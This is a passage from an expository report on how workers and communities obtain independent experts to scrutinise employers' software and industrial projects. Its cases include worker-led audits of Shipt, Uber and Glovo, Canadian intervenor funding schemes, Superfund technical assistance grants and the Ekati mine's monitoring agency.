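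The project's clearest effect was on collective agreements. Local unions negotiated "data agreements" with employers, and in 1975 the national union and employers' confederations signed a general one. It entitled employees to information about planned computer systems in language non-specialists could understand. It also let them elect a representative for computer questions, often called a data shop steward. Norwegian law later gave employees a right to take part in designing such systems.

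There is much less evidence that the systems themselves changed. Philip Kraft and Jørgen Bansler argued in 1994 that the Scandinavian projects had made little difference to ordinary workplaces. Morten Kyng, a Danish computer scientist who had taken part in some of the projects, disagreed. Some researchers had become dissatisfied with reacting to technology that managers had already chosen. In the 1980s the UTOPIA project worked with Nordic graphic workers' unions to design tools for newspaper production, because workers had more influence over a system that did not yet exist. None of this evidence comes from a controlled comparison between workplaces with union experts and similar workplaces without them.

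In Sweden, the Co-Determination Act of 1976 requires an employer to negotiate with the union before deciding on an important change, although the employer can go ahead if they fail to agree. Under a 1982 agreement between the main private-sector organisations, local unions can bring in an *employee consultant* when a planned change is important for the company's finances and for jobs. The union chooses the consultant and negotiates the scope and cost with the company before the work starts. The company pays reasonable costs.

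These conditions suit an economist checking the case for closing a factory better than an engineer testing software. A union might struggle to show that a new scheduling program matters enough to the company's finances and jobs to meet them, even if the program makes many people's working hours worse. There seems to be no study of whether employee consultants have changed the computer systems that Swedish companies install.

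### Seeing the system or only its description

| | Germany | Platform Work Directive | Sweden | Norwegian project, 1970s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Works council | Workers' representatives | Local union | Metalworkers' union |
| Who can object | Employer must consent, unless a court overrides it | Platform can dispute the need or the cost | Employer can dispute the scope and cost | Employers could limit cooperation |
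| Who pays | Employer | Platform with over 250 workers in the country | Employer, within reason | Public research funds |
| Access | Workplace and information the council is entitled to | Information given in consultation | Information given in negotiations | Members' knowledge of systems at their own plants |
| Timing | Before launch, if the tool can monitor staff | Before introduction or substantial change | Before the employer decides | During planning and use |
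| Enforcement | Labour court and conciliation committee | National courts and penalties | Damages if the employer does not negotiate | Bargaining, then data agreements |

Affected people or their representatives choose the expert in all four cases, but none of these arrangements explicitly includes a right to test the software. Representatives seem to have the best chance of seeing the software when they can delay its launch. A German council that doubts the shift-scheduling program can refuse to sign until its expert has run a few hundred past rosters through it. The platform couriers' representatives could ask for the same test, but the directive gives them only a right to be consulted, so the platform could refuse, receive their opinion and launch the software anyway. They would then have to go to court for the evidence or study the platform without its cooperation, as some workers' groups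 have done.

The German employer's veto over the expert does less damage when the council has a right to joint decision over the software, because an employer that rejects every candidate also delays its own software. Where the council has no such right, as with ChatGPT in Hamburg, the employer can refuse the expert and introduce the tool anyway. French employers face a similar delay if they challenge the need for an expert in court.

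Leverage over the employer does not help if only the software's supplier has the evidence. The employer could make the supplier's cooperation with an expert a condition of the contract, but it has much less bargaining power after signing. For rented software, an expert who arrives before the contract is signed may therefore see more than one with stronger legal rights who arrives afterwards.

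## Audits of deployed algorithms run for workers and communities

People without a legal right to an expert can still study an algorithm from its effects on them. Each payment, job offer or refused request is a record of one of its decisions, and a few thousand such records may show a pattern that no single worker could see. This doesn't require the company's agreement, but people have to share their records and someone has to analyse them. Workers have seldom chosen the analyst themselves.

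### Shipt's new pay formula

Shipt, an American grocery delivery company owned by the retailer Target, used to pay its workers $5 an order plus 7.5% of the value of the goods. In 2020 it began to replace this with an unpublished formula based partly on mileage and time spent in the shop. Shipt said the new formula would match pay more closely to effort. Some workers said their pay had gone down.

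Worker organisers began collecting screenshots of pay histories and copying them into a spreadsheet by hand. That summer, they and Coworker.org, a nonprofit that supports workers, made contact with researchers at MIT. *Bargaining with the Black-Box* (Calacci and Pentland, 2022) describes the program that resulted. Workers sent it screenshots by text message, and it extracted the figures and could send back a summary of their pay. The organisers preferred text messages to a website because many workers have no computer. The organisers and researchers agreed on the research questions together.

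By October 2020, 201 workers had sent in 5,684 orders. The researchers dropped workers with fewer than ten orders and records that looked wrong, which left 5,271 orders from 140 workers. For each order paid under the new formula, they calculated what the old one would have paid. Average pay had risen by $0.57 an order, but about 41% of the workers had taken a pay cut, and half of those had lost at least 10%. The same people tended to earn less under the new formula week after week.

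Comparing each order with itself makes the result more reliable despite the small sample, because a different mix of orders under the new formula can't skew it. The sample is a bigger problem for the 41% figure. Organisers recruited people through worker forums as part of a campaign about the change, and the 140 participants were less than 0.1% of Shipt's workforce of about 200,000. Workers who suspected a cut had more reason to take part, so the share across the whole company could be much lower.

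Misread screenshots are another possible source of error, because the program sometimes dropped a digit and turned a $16 order into a $6 one. The researchers identified the new formula by looking for payments that didn't match the old one, so a misread payment under the old formula could look like a severe cut under the new one. They removed orders whose pay and tip didn't add up to the recorded total, which should have caught many of these mistakes.

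The hourly pay figures are rougher because Calacci and Pentland counted all the time between a worker's first and last delivery of the day, including any breaks or jobs for other apps. On that basis, 35% of shifts paid less than the state minimum wage before tips.

Shipt replied that some orders would pay more and others less, but that average base pay had stayed consistent. MIT Media Lab's *Shipt's effort-based model is cutting pay for 40% of workers, study shows* acknowledges that the findings are consistent with this claim. Average pay can hold steady, or even rise, while two-fifths of workers earn less. A spokesperson also told Modern Retail, in *Shipt shoppers are the latest entrants*, that workers see a guaranteed minimum for each order before they accept it. That helps workers decide whether to take an order, but doesn't show whether the old formula would have paid more.

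Calacci and Pentland could not explain why some workers lost and others gained. The only other information they had collected was where people worked, and which state they worked in made no clear difference.

### Uber's pay, from Uber's own files

Drivers in Britain had a better source than screenshots, because people in the UK and the EU have a legal right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that represents gig workers, requests this data on drivers' behalf, and Uber typically sends 40 to 45 files for each driver.

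In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues analysed the files of 258 Uber drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. They compared drivers' work before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in early 2023. Uber had previously kept a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25%. It now sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for every trip, and the app does not show drivers what the passenger paid.

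Fifteen drivers helped decide what the study should measure. One had asked a passenger about the fare and learned she had paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32. Uber has since banned drivers from asking passengers about fares.

The result for hourly pay depends heavily on what counts as work. Uber counts the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger. A British employment tribunal also counted the time drivers spend waiting for the next trip. In the year after the change, average hourly pay adjusted for inflation was 3% lower on Uber's definition (£35.91, down from £37.01) and 14% lower on the tribunal's (£19.06, down from £22.20). These figures are before costs such as fuel and insurance. An auditor who accepted Uber's definition could have reported only a slight fall without making any calculation errors.

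Uber had told the BBC that its share of fares had been stable for years, and Binns and colleagues found that the average was still 25%. But the median had risen to 29%, and Uber took more than half of some fares. It also tended to take a larger share of expensive trips, which an average of percentages doesn't show. For example, if Uber takes 25% of a £10 trip and 25% of a £40 trip, it receives £12.50. If it takes 10% of the first and 40% of the second, its average share is still 25%, but it receives £17.

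The study estimates that the amount Uber kept after paying the driver rose from £8.47 to £11.70 for each hour on a trip, an increase of 38%. Uber has other costs to cover from this amount, so it is not profit. Some of the rise may be general inflation, since the paper describes adjusting drivers' pay for inflation but does not mention adjusting this figure.

Of the 114 drivers with records covering the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Their pay also became harder to predict from experience. A statistical model trained on trips from 2021 explained 84% of the variation in pay in 2022, but one trained on 2022 did far worse on 2023 than guessing the average every time. A model trained on 2023 worked well for 2024, so drivers may be able to learn the new pattern if Uber doesn't change it again.

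The study can't show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in hourly pay. Passenger demand and the number of drivers were changing too, and several drivers at the workshop blamed their longer waits on a recruitment drive. The study also relied on 258 volunteers from about 100,000 drivers in the UK, and those with complaints about Uber may have been more likely to sign up.

In February 2022 the field for passengers' fares in Uber's files stopped matching what they paid, and it became reliable again only around the time dynamic pricing began. The comparison of Uber's share therefore has no data for the year immediately before dynamic pricing. The files also lacked a common trip number, so the researchers had to match payments to trips by their timestamps. When Uber began showing drivers its average weekly share, it calculated the figure differently, by subtracting passengers' discounts and outside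 charges, so Uber and the researchers could publish different numbers that were both correct by their own definitions.

### Testing Glovo's app

According to *Reverse engineering per le masse* (Priori, 2024), the delivery company Glovo closed a courier's account in Italy the day after the courier joined a strike. Glovo blamed a technical error. When the courier's lawyer asked for the data behind the decision, the company replied that it had kept only contract and registration details.

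Priori worked with Tracking Exposed, a group that analyses digital platforms and later became Reversing.Works. The group could not study the closed account, so it found another courier willing to lend one. Priori installed Glovo's courier app on a clean Android device, left it running untouched for 48 hours, and recorded each time the app looked up the device's location and what it sent over the internet.

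Glovo's courier app kept recording the courier's location when they were not working, including just before 2 a.m. It also sent personal details and locations to other companies. Two of them, Braze and mParticle, did not appear in Glovo's privacy policy, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Food delivery service Glovo*. The data included a rating of 4.5 that didn't match any score the company showed its couriers. Priori ran the analysis in July 2021, September 2022 and July 2023, with similar results.

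A single account would be useless for estimating average pay, but it is much better evidence about an app that thousands of couriers install. The test still could not show what anyone did with the data, or whether the hidden rating affected the jobs couriers received. Glovo declined to comment when AlgorithmWatch asked about the rating.

This kind of evidence also goes out of date quickly, because Glovo releases a new version of the app about once a week. Digital Freedom Fund's *Unlawful location monitoring of Glovo riders* reports that Italy's data protection authority rejected the group's first warning, in 2022, because the data was too old. The group ran new tests and sent a technical report in 2023, which the authority accepted. The fund supported the case with a grant of €44,500.

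By then the authority was already investigating Foodinho, Glovo's Italian subsidiary, for another reason. Its decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), says the case began with press reports about Sebastian Galassi, a courier who died after a crash in Florence in October 2022 while making a delivery. The company had then deactivated his account. Inspectors visited in December 2022 and in February and March 2023, then returned in July after someone sent them a report about how the courier app handled data.

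Foodinho had to open its systems to the inspectors, who found information that nobody could have found with a phone. In Florence, the company's "excellence score" weighted the number of orders a courier had delivered at 45%, customers' ratings at 33%, working at the busiest times at 17% and missed shifts at 5%. The company had deactivated 6,369 accounts in Italy in 2022 and blocked 53,861. It said that an employee had closed Galassi's account by hand so that nobody else could use it, and that the system had then sent him a standard message by mistake.

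In November 2024, Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho €5 million. In EDRi's *Italian DPA's €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers' rights*, Reversing.Works says it uncovered two of the problems behind the fine, the tracking of riders outside working hours and the sharing of data with undisclosed companies. It does not claim to have uncovered Foodinho's unlawful use of biometric data. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) reports that the authority also ordered Foodinho to prevent discriminatory uses of customer ratings. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, Foodinho said it would not contest the corrective measures and would pay the fine at a reduced rate. It asked for more time to make the changes and received another 90 days.

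### Whose auditors were they?

| | Shipt | Uber | Glovo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who began the inquiry | Worker organisers | Researchers, with a workers' nonprofit | Technical investigators, after a lawyer's request failed |
| Who set the questions | Organisers and researchers | Drivers, the nonprofit and researchers | Investigators |
| Evidence | Workers' screenshots | Uber's files, which drivers requested | Tests of the app |
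| Sample | 140 workers, 5,271 orders | 258 drivers, 1.5 million trips | One account, tested three times |
| Company's reply | Average base pay stayed consistent | Average share stayed stable | No comment on the hidden rating, but accepted the regulator's measures |

None of these groups of workers compared several auditors and appointed one, as a French works council does. Shipt's workers came closest, because they had started investigating before any researcher was involved. The Oxford Martin School, a research institute at the University of Oxford, supported the Uber study, so the drivers were partners rather than clients. Glovo's couriers supplied an account and a grievance, but the investigators decided how to use them.

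People can benefit from an audit they didn't start. The *FairFare* researchers had a grant before they had a partner, and they found that organisers in Colorado badly wanted data. The organisers believed legislators took company lobbyists more seriously because the lobbyists could cite internal figures. Binns and colleagues credit the project with influencing a Colorado law that makes platforms tell drivers the fare, distance and direction of a trip before they accept it.

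Workers also controlled access to the data, a power that the audited company usually holds. Worker Info Exchange kept the drivers' original files on a laptop that only one senior employee could use, and gave the Oxford researchers a version without names. Researchers who published something unwelcome might not get the next set of files, which puts some pressure on them to find fault.

The published results don't suggest that allegiance to the workers biased the researchers. Calacci and Pentland reported that average pay at Shipt had gone up, and Binns and colleagues confirmed Uber's claim about its average share, though neither finding helped the workers' campaigns. The Oxford team also published its code and data, so Uber could check the calculations. But the team says it wanted its work to serve existing struggles for worker justice, and allegiance could still have affected which results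 the team emphasised, as it sometimes did with the court experts McAuliff and Arter studied.

### Residents as auditors

The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, has tried to turn such partnerships into a standard method. In its *Community-led AI Audits*, people identify a system they suspect is harming them. Auditors then interview those affected, study how the system works and find out who is responsible for it. Community members help gather evidence by sharing their records or taking part in experiments. The findings may end up in a campaign, a proposal to a regulator or a lawsuit. Choosing the system to audit is not quite the same as choosing the auditor, because Eticas supplies the method.

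The foundation's 2026 guide covers six audits in four countries. One concerns a parole tool that officials had applied to 7,713 prisoners. That figure measures the tool's reach, not how many cases the auditors checked or how often the tool was wrong. To measure its errors, an auditor would need to know what prisoners did after release, and nobody can observe what those who stayed in prison would have done if released.

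In another of the audits, a ride-hailing service was unavailable 27% of the time in Roma neighbourhoods. This would point to discrimination only if the service was available more often in similar non-Roma neighbourhoods at the same hours, since drivers may be scarce anywhere far from a city centre. If the audit made only 100 attempts to book a ride, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 36%, while 1,000 attempts would narrow that range to 24% to 30%. The 27% figure comes from Eticas, which has an interest in showing that its method works.

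Communities might also do some of the judging themselves. In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked 110 people without special expertise to assess descriptions of AI systems that governments might use, such as one that ranks applicants for public housing. Each person assessed up to three of the 13 systems. Participants rated the risk of a mistake, named the groups it might harm and said which group the designers should put first.

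Participants rated the danger of a system for detecting immigration fraud at an average of 4.33 out of 5, compared with 3.20 for one that manages renewable energy. Their ratings rose only slightly with the researchers' own severity ratings, by about 0.6 of a point from the bottom of the researchers' five-point scale to the top.

In 81.5% of the assessments, people named at least one group that the researchers also considered at risk, but on average they found only about half of the groups on the researchers' list. They seldom overlooked race or national origin, but they missed gender half the time it was relevant, age more than half the time and parents about 70% of the time. They also named some groups, such as veterans, that the researchers hadn't listed for any system. The researchers' list is also a judgement, so some of these differences may be reasonable disagreements rather than mistakes.

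People did not always want designers to prioritize the groups they thought a system would harm. They mentioned veterans and parents more often as victims than as priorities, while the reverse was true of people on low incomes. Jackson and colleagues see this as a gap between noticing bias and deciding what to do about it, but the differences they report are small enough to be due to chance.

The participants came from Prolific, a website where people sign up for research studies, and had no personal stake in the systems. They had also seen an example in which a fictional social worker assessed a hiring program, which may have encouraged them to look for unfairness. Uber's drivers, by contrast, already had specific suspicions about their pay and knew which records might confirm them. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what ordinary members of the public would notice than of what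 affected people would. It gives some reason to hand lay auditors a checklist of groups to consider, so that they don't stop at the most familiar ones.

### What stays out of sight

Outside audits work best when people have their own evidence of the outcome they care about. Workers know what they earned, and anyone can check whether a ride is available. But a job applicant may receive only a rejection, and would need other applicants' results and qualifications to tell whether the software was unfair.

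Even good records of a system's results seldom show why the system produced them. The Shipt workers could show who lost money, but they would have needed internal tests or emails to show whether Shipt had forecast the losses before it introduced the formula. Uber's trip records also cannot establish whether the company sets pay according to what each driver will tolerate. The Oxford paper's clearest evidence of Uber's aims is a call with investors in which its chief executive spoke of "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". Outsiders usually need a cooperative company, a regulator with powers of inspection or a court order to see training data or source code.

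Companies can also cut off access to evidence, whether or not they mean to. Uber's ban on asking about fares removed the drivers' simplest check. In 2022, Priori found that a component of Glovo's app had begun to block connections through the monitoring software, and Priori had to disable that protection to continue the test. On the apps studied in *FairFare*, ride offers disappear after 15 to 30 seconds, which makes taking screenshots while driving impractical and dangerous.

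An outside audit usually comes after the harm, because the records it relies on don't exist until the system is in use. Shipt's workers, for example, could prove they were underpaid only after it had happened. A German works council, by contrast, may be able to hold back new software until its expert has seen it.

These audits take skills and time that few groups of workers have. At the time of their paper, Calacci and Pentland knew of no worker group that had used their tool without a researcher's help. Binns and colleagues warn that getting data from platforms often requires complaints to regulators and legal representation. Groups that can't afford an expert depend on a grant-funded researcher taking an interest in them.

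## Environmental hearings that fund experts for affected communities

Communities facing a new pipeline, mine or landfill have sometimes received money to hire an expert instead of waiting for a researcher to take an interest. The money often goes to *intervenors*, people or groups other than the project's proposer who have the right to take part in its official hearing. The intervenors choose the expert, and the government or the company behind the project pays. Canada has funded intervenors in some form since the 1970s.

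### The Berger inquiry

In March 1974 the Canadian government asked Thomas Berger, a judge from British Columbia, to study how a gas pipeline through the Mackenzie Valley would affect the people, economy and environment of Canada's north-west. Arctic Gas, a group of companies that wanted to build it, had filed 32 volumes of material. Indigenous organisations, environmental groups, northern towns and local businesses wanted to respond but couldn't afford to do so properly.

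Berger persuaded the government to fund them. As he explains in the report of the Mackenzie Valley Pipeline Inquiry (1977), a group had to show five things:

- a clear interest that the inquiry ought to hear about
- a substantial contribution to make by representing that interest separately
- a record of concern for it
- too little money of its own
- a definite plan for the funds and the ability to account for them

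Groups that qualified for funding chose which researchers and witnesses to hire. Berger thought the groups could be independent only if the money came without conditions.

The groups received $1.77 million, about 36% of the inquiry's total cost at the time. The oil and gas industry had reportedly spent about $50 million on pipeline studies, about 28 times as much.

They could also read those studies. Berger made every party list all the relevant reports it held, and any other party could ask for a copy. A party that was refused a copy could apply for a subpoena, but nobody ever needed to. An AI regulator could make a developer list every test it had run on a system, which would make expert mining harder to hide.

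Berger recommended a ten-year ban on building in the Mackenzie Valley so that Indigenous land claims could be settled first, and the government accepted this, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Berger Commission*. ABlawg (2016), a Canadian law blog, notes that the Indigenous intervenors had argued for exactly that. The recommendation can't be credited to their funded experts alone, because Berger also heard from almost a thousand people at hearings in 35 northern communities. He relied on Inuit hunters as well as biologists to assess the dangers to the Beaufort Sea.

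The companies behind the pipeline had also given $3.5 million, twice what all the intervenors together received, to a panel of scientists and engineers called the Environment Protection Board. After four years the panel published a report that criticised many parts of the Arctic Gas plan. Berger says the industry never tried to interfere. Like METR's reviews of Anthropic, the report shows that experts can criticise the company that brought them in, at least when they have enough time and money and can publish freely.

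### Ontario makes the developer pay

Berger's tests became the model for most later Canadian schemes. *Helping "Concerned Volunteers Working out of Their Kitchens"*, by the law professors Valiante and Bogart (1993), traces what followed. In Ontario, boards that held hearings on energy and the environment tried to make developers pay intervenors in advance. In 1985 a court ruled that they couldn't do so without a new law, and the province passed one in 1988.

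The Government of Ontario's *Intervenor Funding Project Act* (1990), to use the date of its consolidated text, began as a three-year trial in April 1989. It worked as follows:

1. The board decided who could intervene and told them that they could apply for money.
2. The hearing then stopped until a funding panel had ruled on every application.
3. The panel was normally one member of the same board, who could not decide anything else in the case.
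4. The panel named a "funding proponent", usually the organisation whose project was under review. It could also name anyone else who stood to make a large financial gain from the decision.
5. The panel set each award and the dates on which the proponent had to pay it. It could reduce or refuse an award that would cause the proponent significant hardship.

The panel was only partly separate from the people hearing the case, since its member was their colleague. But it kept them from deciding whether an intervenor deserved money and then judging that intervenor's evidence.

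An intervenor could get money only for issues that affected a significant part of the public and went beyond private interests. The panel then considered Berger's tests and two new ones: whether the group had tried to raise money elsewhere, and whether it had tried to bring similar groups together. Panels usually expected a group to meet every test but occasionally waived one.

The intervenor chose its own experts and gave the panel a plan for spending the money. The panel capped spending on consultants and expert witnesses, and it paid lawyers at the legal aid rate. The developer could dispute the budget but, unlike a German employer, could not veto the expert. If a group broke the conditions of its award without good reason, the board could make the group's directors repay the money personally, which may have put off some volunteers.

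The Act funded experts but gave them no right to enter a site or see the developer's files. Their access depended on the board's procedures.

In the first three years, panels awarded $25 million to 71 applicants in 22 hearings. But $23 million of this went to intervenors in one hearing, on the long-term electricity plan of Ontario Hydro, the province's publicly owned power company. The other 21 hearings shared about $2 million, an average of roughly $95,000 each. Outside the Hydro case, half the awards at the Environmental Assessment Board were below $21,000, and half those at the Ontario Energy Board were below $30,000.

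Ontario Hydro spent nearly two years presenting its evidence, changed the plan significantly and then withdrew it in January 1993. The board never ruled on the plan, so the best-funded intervention produced no decision to evaluate. Valiante and Bogart don't say whether the intervenors' experts influenced the changes or the withdrawal.

In 1992 professors Valiante and Bogart evaluated the trial for the province and concluded that it had increased both the number and the quality of interventions. Intervenors, boards and developers overwhelmingly supported funding in their submissions. The developers' support is the most persuasive because they were paying. But the professors say they favour such funding, and they did not test whether the experts were accurate or whether boards made better decisions.

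### Public money, with limits on how to use it

Canada's federal government set up a regular funding programme in 1991, with $8.5 million for six years. An independent committee reviewed applications and advised the head of the federal assessment office, who made the final decision. Groups could spend the money on experts and research, starting while officials were still deciding what the developer had to study. The programme gave priority to people whose way of life or livelihood a project would directly affect. The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada runs the current version under a 2019 law.

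In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers technical assistance grants to people who live near sites in Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up the most dangerous toxic waste. As of February 2026, EPA rules let a local group use a grant to hire an independent adviser to interpret the official studies and comment on them.

The most detailed assessment comes from Hembra (1992) of the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. *EPA's Superfund TAG Program* reports that grants were normally worth up to $50,000, or about 0.2% of the average clean-up cost. Communities also had to cover 20% of their spending themselves unless EPA excused them.

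To keep advisers independent, the grants excluded anyone who had worked on the site for EPA or for a company that might be liable for the pollution. One small community in Colorado called more than 100 potential advisers and received a single bid, because the others had done such work or wanted to stay free to do it. A similarly strict rule for AI auditors can leave affected people with almost no choice where most people with the right skills have worked for a developer or hope to.

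EPA also refused to let communities use the money to take new samples or dispute its decisions. If an adviser thought EPA had taken samples in the wrong places, the adviser could say so but couldn't use the grant to check. Some communities found this very frustrating. They had chosen the adviser, but EPA decided what the adviser could do, even though the adviser was reviewing EPA's work.

Nine of the ten communities that Hembra's office asked were satisfied with their advisers. They said the advisers had explained the hazards and assessed important EPA documents, and some felt they had gained more influence over the clean-up. Hembra doesn't identify a clean-up plan that changed because of the advisers. The office picked the ten communities itself, and a community may be most satisfied with an adviser who agrees with it.

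### A permanent watchdog at a diamond mine

A mine can run for decades after the board makes its decision and the hearing ends. When Canada approved its first diamond mine, Ekati, in the Northwest Territories, the company and two governments agreed to create a body to monitor the mine until the company had finished restoring the land. The Independent Environmental Monitoring Agency's *Consolidated Environmental Agreement for the Ekati Diamond Project* (2019) sets out how that body works.

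The agency has seven directors. Four Indigenous organisations appoint one each. The company and the federal and territorial governments jointly appoint the other three after consulting those organisations. None of the directors represents whoever appointed them.

The mine's owner funds the agency. If the two cannot agree on a budget, the governments try to help, and the dispute can then go to arbitration. The owner must give the agency whatever information it reasonably can. The agency publishes its reports, and the owner and governments must give written reasons if they reject its recommendations.

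Ross (2003), a professor who had been on the board from the start, describes its best-known success in *The Independent Environmental Watchdog*. The agency's fisheries expert, Peter McCart, noticed in the company's measurements that oxygen levels under the winter ice of Kodiak Lake were still satisfactory but falling fast enough to threaten the fish. After he told the company, it stopped sending treated sewage into the lake and pumped air into the water.

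The company had already collected the data McCart used, but he looked at the trend as well as the latest reading. This finding supports having a skilled outsider with continuous access to the data and a company willing to act on a warning. It doesn't show that the Indigenous organisations picked better experts, because McCart seems to have been one of the three directors chosen by the company and governments. Ross lists a retired fisheries consultant among those three.

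In 2000 a consulting firm, the Macleod Institute, reviewed the agency and found that its independence had made it harder for the agency to work with others. The agency began to cooperate more closely with the company and regulators, and Ross says they accepted more of its suggestions. An embedded AI evaluator could face the same difficulty, because the good relations that help it get changes made may also make it reluctant to criticise.

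More than 20 years later, the agency was still criticising the mine's owner, now Burgundy Diamond Mines. In July 2025, in its *Comments on the 2024 Environmental Agreement Annual Report, Ekati Diamond Mine* (2025), the agency objected that the company's summary left out breaches of its water licence and gave too little detail on mercury and selenium in fish. Burgundy filed a revised version, the *2024 Annual Water Licence and Environmental Agreement Report* (2025), that October. The territorial government can also demand revisions, so the agency's objections may not have been the only reason for the new version.

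The two also disagree about what the data mean. The agency's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025) says selenium in the livers of round whitefish from one lake was above the warning level, as it had been in the three previous surveys. Burgundy sees no cause for concern, since Indigenous people don't eat those livers. The agency is worried about the fish themselves, which seem to be producing fewer eggs. Both could be reading the same measurement correctly, because Burgundy is considering the risk to people and the agency the risk to fish reproduction.

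The agency is also careful about causes. Almost all the lake trout sampled had more mercury than the mine's screening value for human consumption, and mercury was rising in lakes directly downstream of the mine's discharges. But the agency points out that fish in Kodiak Lake, which is not downstream of the discharges, also have high mercury levels, a fact it could have left out if it wanted only to blame the mine.

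A more serious weakness of company funding is that the company can run short of money. By January 2026, Burgundy was under court protection from its creditors, according to Arctic Canadian Diamond Company's *Interim Closure and Reclamation Plan (ICRP) 2025 Annual Progress Report* (2026). In its *Surveillance Network Program (SNP) Monthly Report, Ekati Diamond Mine* (2026), the company put off reporting February's water chemistry results because of "financial constraints". The agency depends on the mine for its budget and most of its data, but it kept working, and in May it found the company's latest environmental impact report unsatisfactory. For both mines and AI developers, a fund that the company had to fill in advance would be safer than yearly payments.

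| | Ontario Act | Federal programme | Superfund grants | Ekati agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the expert | Intervenor | Participating group | Local group, under EPA's hiring rules | Indigenous organisations choose four directors; company and governments choose three |
| Who pays | Developer | Federal government | EPA, with a local contribution | Mine's owner |
| Access | Evidence in the hearing | Assessment documents and the group's own research | Official studies and site visits, but no new sampling | Information the company can reasonably provide |
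| Effect on decisions | More and better interventions; no ruling in the largest case | No systematic evaluation by 1993 | Some communities reported more influence | Company changed how it handled sewage |

### Who may speak for the people affected

All of these schemes need a way to decide who the affected people are and who can act for them. In France, employees elect the works council that represents them. Most communities near a mine, and most people who use or are affected by an AI system, have no body elected for this purpose.

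Ontario chose which groups to fund mainly by their record. This helped keep out groups created to get the money, but it favoured established organisations over neighbours who had come together because of the project. The NRCB, an Alberta board that reviews large projects, looks instead at how close people are to the harm. People may qualify for funding if they live or work near the site, can see or hear it, or regularly use water or land that the project would affect, but not just because they have a special interest in the project.

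The two approaches would lead to different people challenging a program that screens job applicants. Ontario's tests would favour a civil rights organisation that had worked on hiring for years, even if none of its staff had applied through the program. Alberta's would favour the rejected applicants, who may not know that software rejected them and have probably never met each other. The organisation is more likely to know which expert to hire, but the applicants have first-hand experience of the process. A funding panel could require the organisation to show that it had consulted some applicants before choosing an expert.

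Choosing an expert is harder when affected people want different things. Superfund allows one grant per site, and when a group applies, EPA tells other local groups so they can come forward. This saves money and encourages the groups to work together, but a minority that distrusts the chosen adviser may get no expert of its own. Ontario also encouraged umbrella groups but could fund a separate group if that group would add something substantial.

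AI systems often divide people in this way. Shipt's new pay formula, for example, left some workers worse off and others better off. An expert representing "the workers" would have had some clients who wanted the old formula back and others who wanted to keep the new one. Both groups could have shared an expert to establish who gained and who lost, but they would have needed separate advice on what to do about it.

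The Ekati agreement avoids some of these arguments by naming the Indigenous organisations in advance. Even so, two First Nations, the Yellowknives Dene and the Łutsel K'e Dene, share one appointment. The directors aren't representatives, so a biologist can serve without claiming to speak for a community. But the communities rely on the agency to keep them informed, and Ross admits that it did not generally succeed in this in its early years.

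If the affected people are not organised, a public official may have to act for them. Valiante and Bogart describe New Jersey's Department of the Public Advocate, set up in 1974, which had separate divisions for groups such as people with mental illness and people with developmental disabilities. Its staff investigated problems and intervened in hearings on their behalf. The equivalent for AI would be an auditor appointed by a regulator with a duty to the affected people. This would protect people who could never form a group, but they would have little power to replace an expert who served them badly.

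Berger's community hearings offer a useful check on anyone who claims to speak for others. Some people alleged that Indigenous witnesses had been induced to say things they didn't believe, but Berger could answer that he had heard the same concerns from hundreds of people, including chiefs and councillors from every community in the region. A panel reviewing an AI system could also hear from individuals directly, to learn whether the funded group and its expert had missed something that mattered to them.

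### Cost, delay and partisan experts

Critics of the Ontario Act said that groups spending other people's money had no reason to focus on important issues, and that lawyers and consultants gained most. They also feared that the cost would discourage worthwhile projects. Valiante and Bogart found that the evidence didn't support these claims and that some awards looked too small. But developers no longer had to disclose what they spent on hearings, so the evaluators couldn't compare the two sides' spending. The Hydro case also shows that a single hearing can be expensive when the law caps each award but not the total.

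Some delay is unavoidable, but who bears it depends on the rules. Ontario stopped the hearing until the panel had settled the funding, so the developer had to wait. Under Superfund, communities took about nine months to get a grant and another six to hire an adviser, while work on the clean-up continued without them. Some communities suspected that EPA wanted to keep them out of important decisions. Fifteen months would be far too long for an AI system that changes every few weeks. A small standing fund and a list of available experts would shorten the wait without holding up every release.

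The federal Canadian programme would not pay for work that duplicated existing studies. That makes sense for a second summary of the same documents, but repeating a measurement can show whether the original was reported honestly, as it did for the researchers who checked pollution readings in Gujarat. Superfund's ban on new sampling prevented this kind of check. A better rule for AI would bar funding for a second literature review but allow an expert to rerun the developer's most important tests.

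The hardest objection to answer is that funded experts may be advocates. Berger expected the environmental groups to argue for the environment, just as the companies argued for their pipeline. As a safeguard, he had each side question the others' experts in public. He also made his own staff publish their 800 pages of recommendations so that everyone could challenge them. Cross-examination can expose a weak argument, but it works less well when only one side has the data or can afford a good lawyer. None of the evaluations measured how often the intervenors' experts were right.

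### Why Ontario let the Act lapse

The Act had an expiry date from the start. After the favourable evaluation in 1992, the government extended it for four years, and it expired on 1 April 1996. By then Mike Harris's Progressive Conservative government was in power in Ontario and determined to cut spending. *Environmental rights now*, from the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank that wants the Act back, blames this austerity for the Act's end and says no government has revived it since.

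Austerity was a reason to end the scheme even though developers paid for it, because many of the developers were public bodies. The $23 million in the Hydro case, for example, was charged to a publicly owned company. The scheme also had an expiry date, so opponents didn't have to win a vote to abolish it. Valiante and Bogart had warned in 1993 that money would strongly influence the decision about the scheme's future, whatever their evaluation had found.

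The boards could still order developers to pay intervenors' costs at the end of a hearing, because that part of the 1988 law had no expiry date. The Ontario Energy Board's *Jurisdictional Review of Intervenor Processes and Cost Awards* shows that several Canadian regulators still use such awards. At the federal level, Bill C-229 would have created a system much like Ontario's, with a funding panel and payment by the developer.

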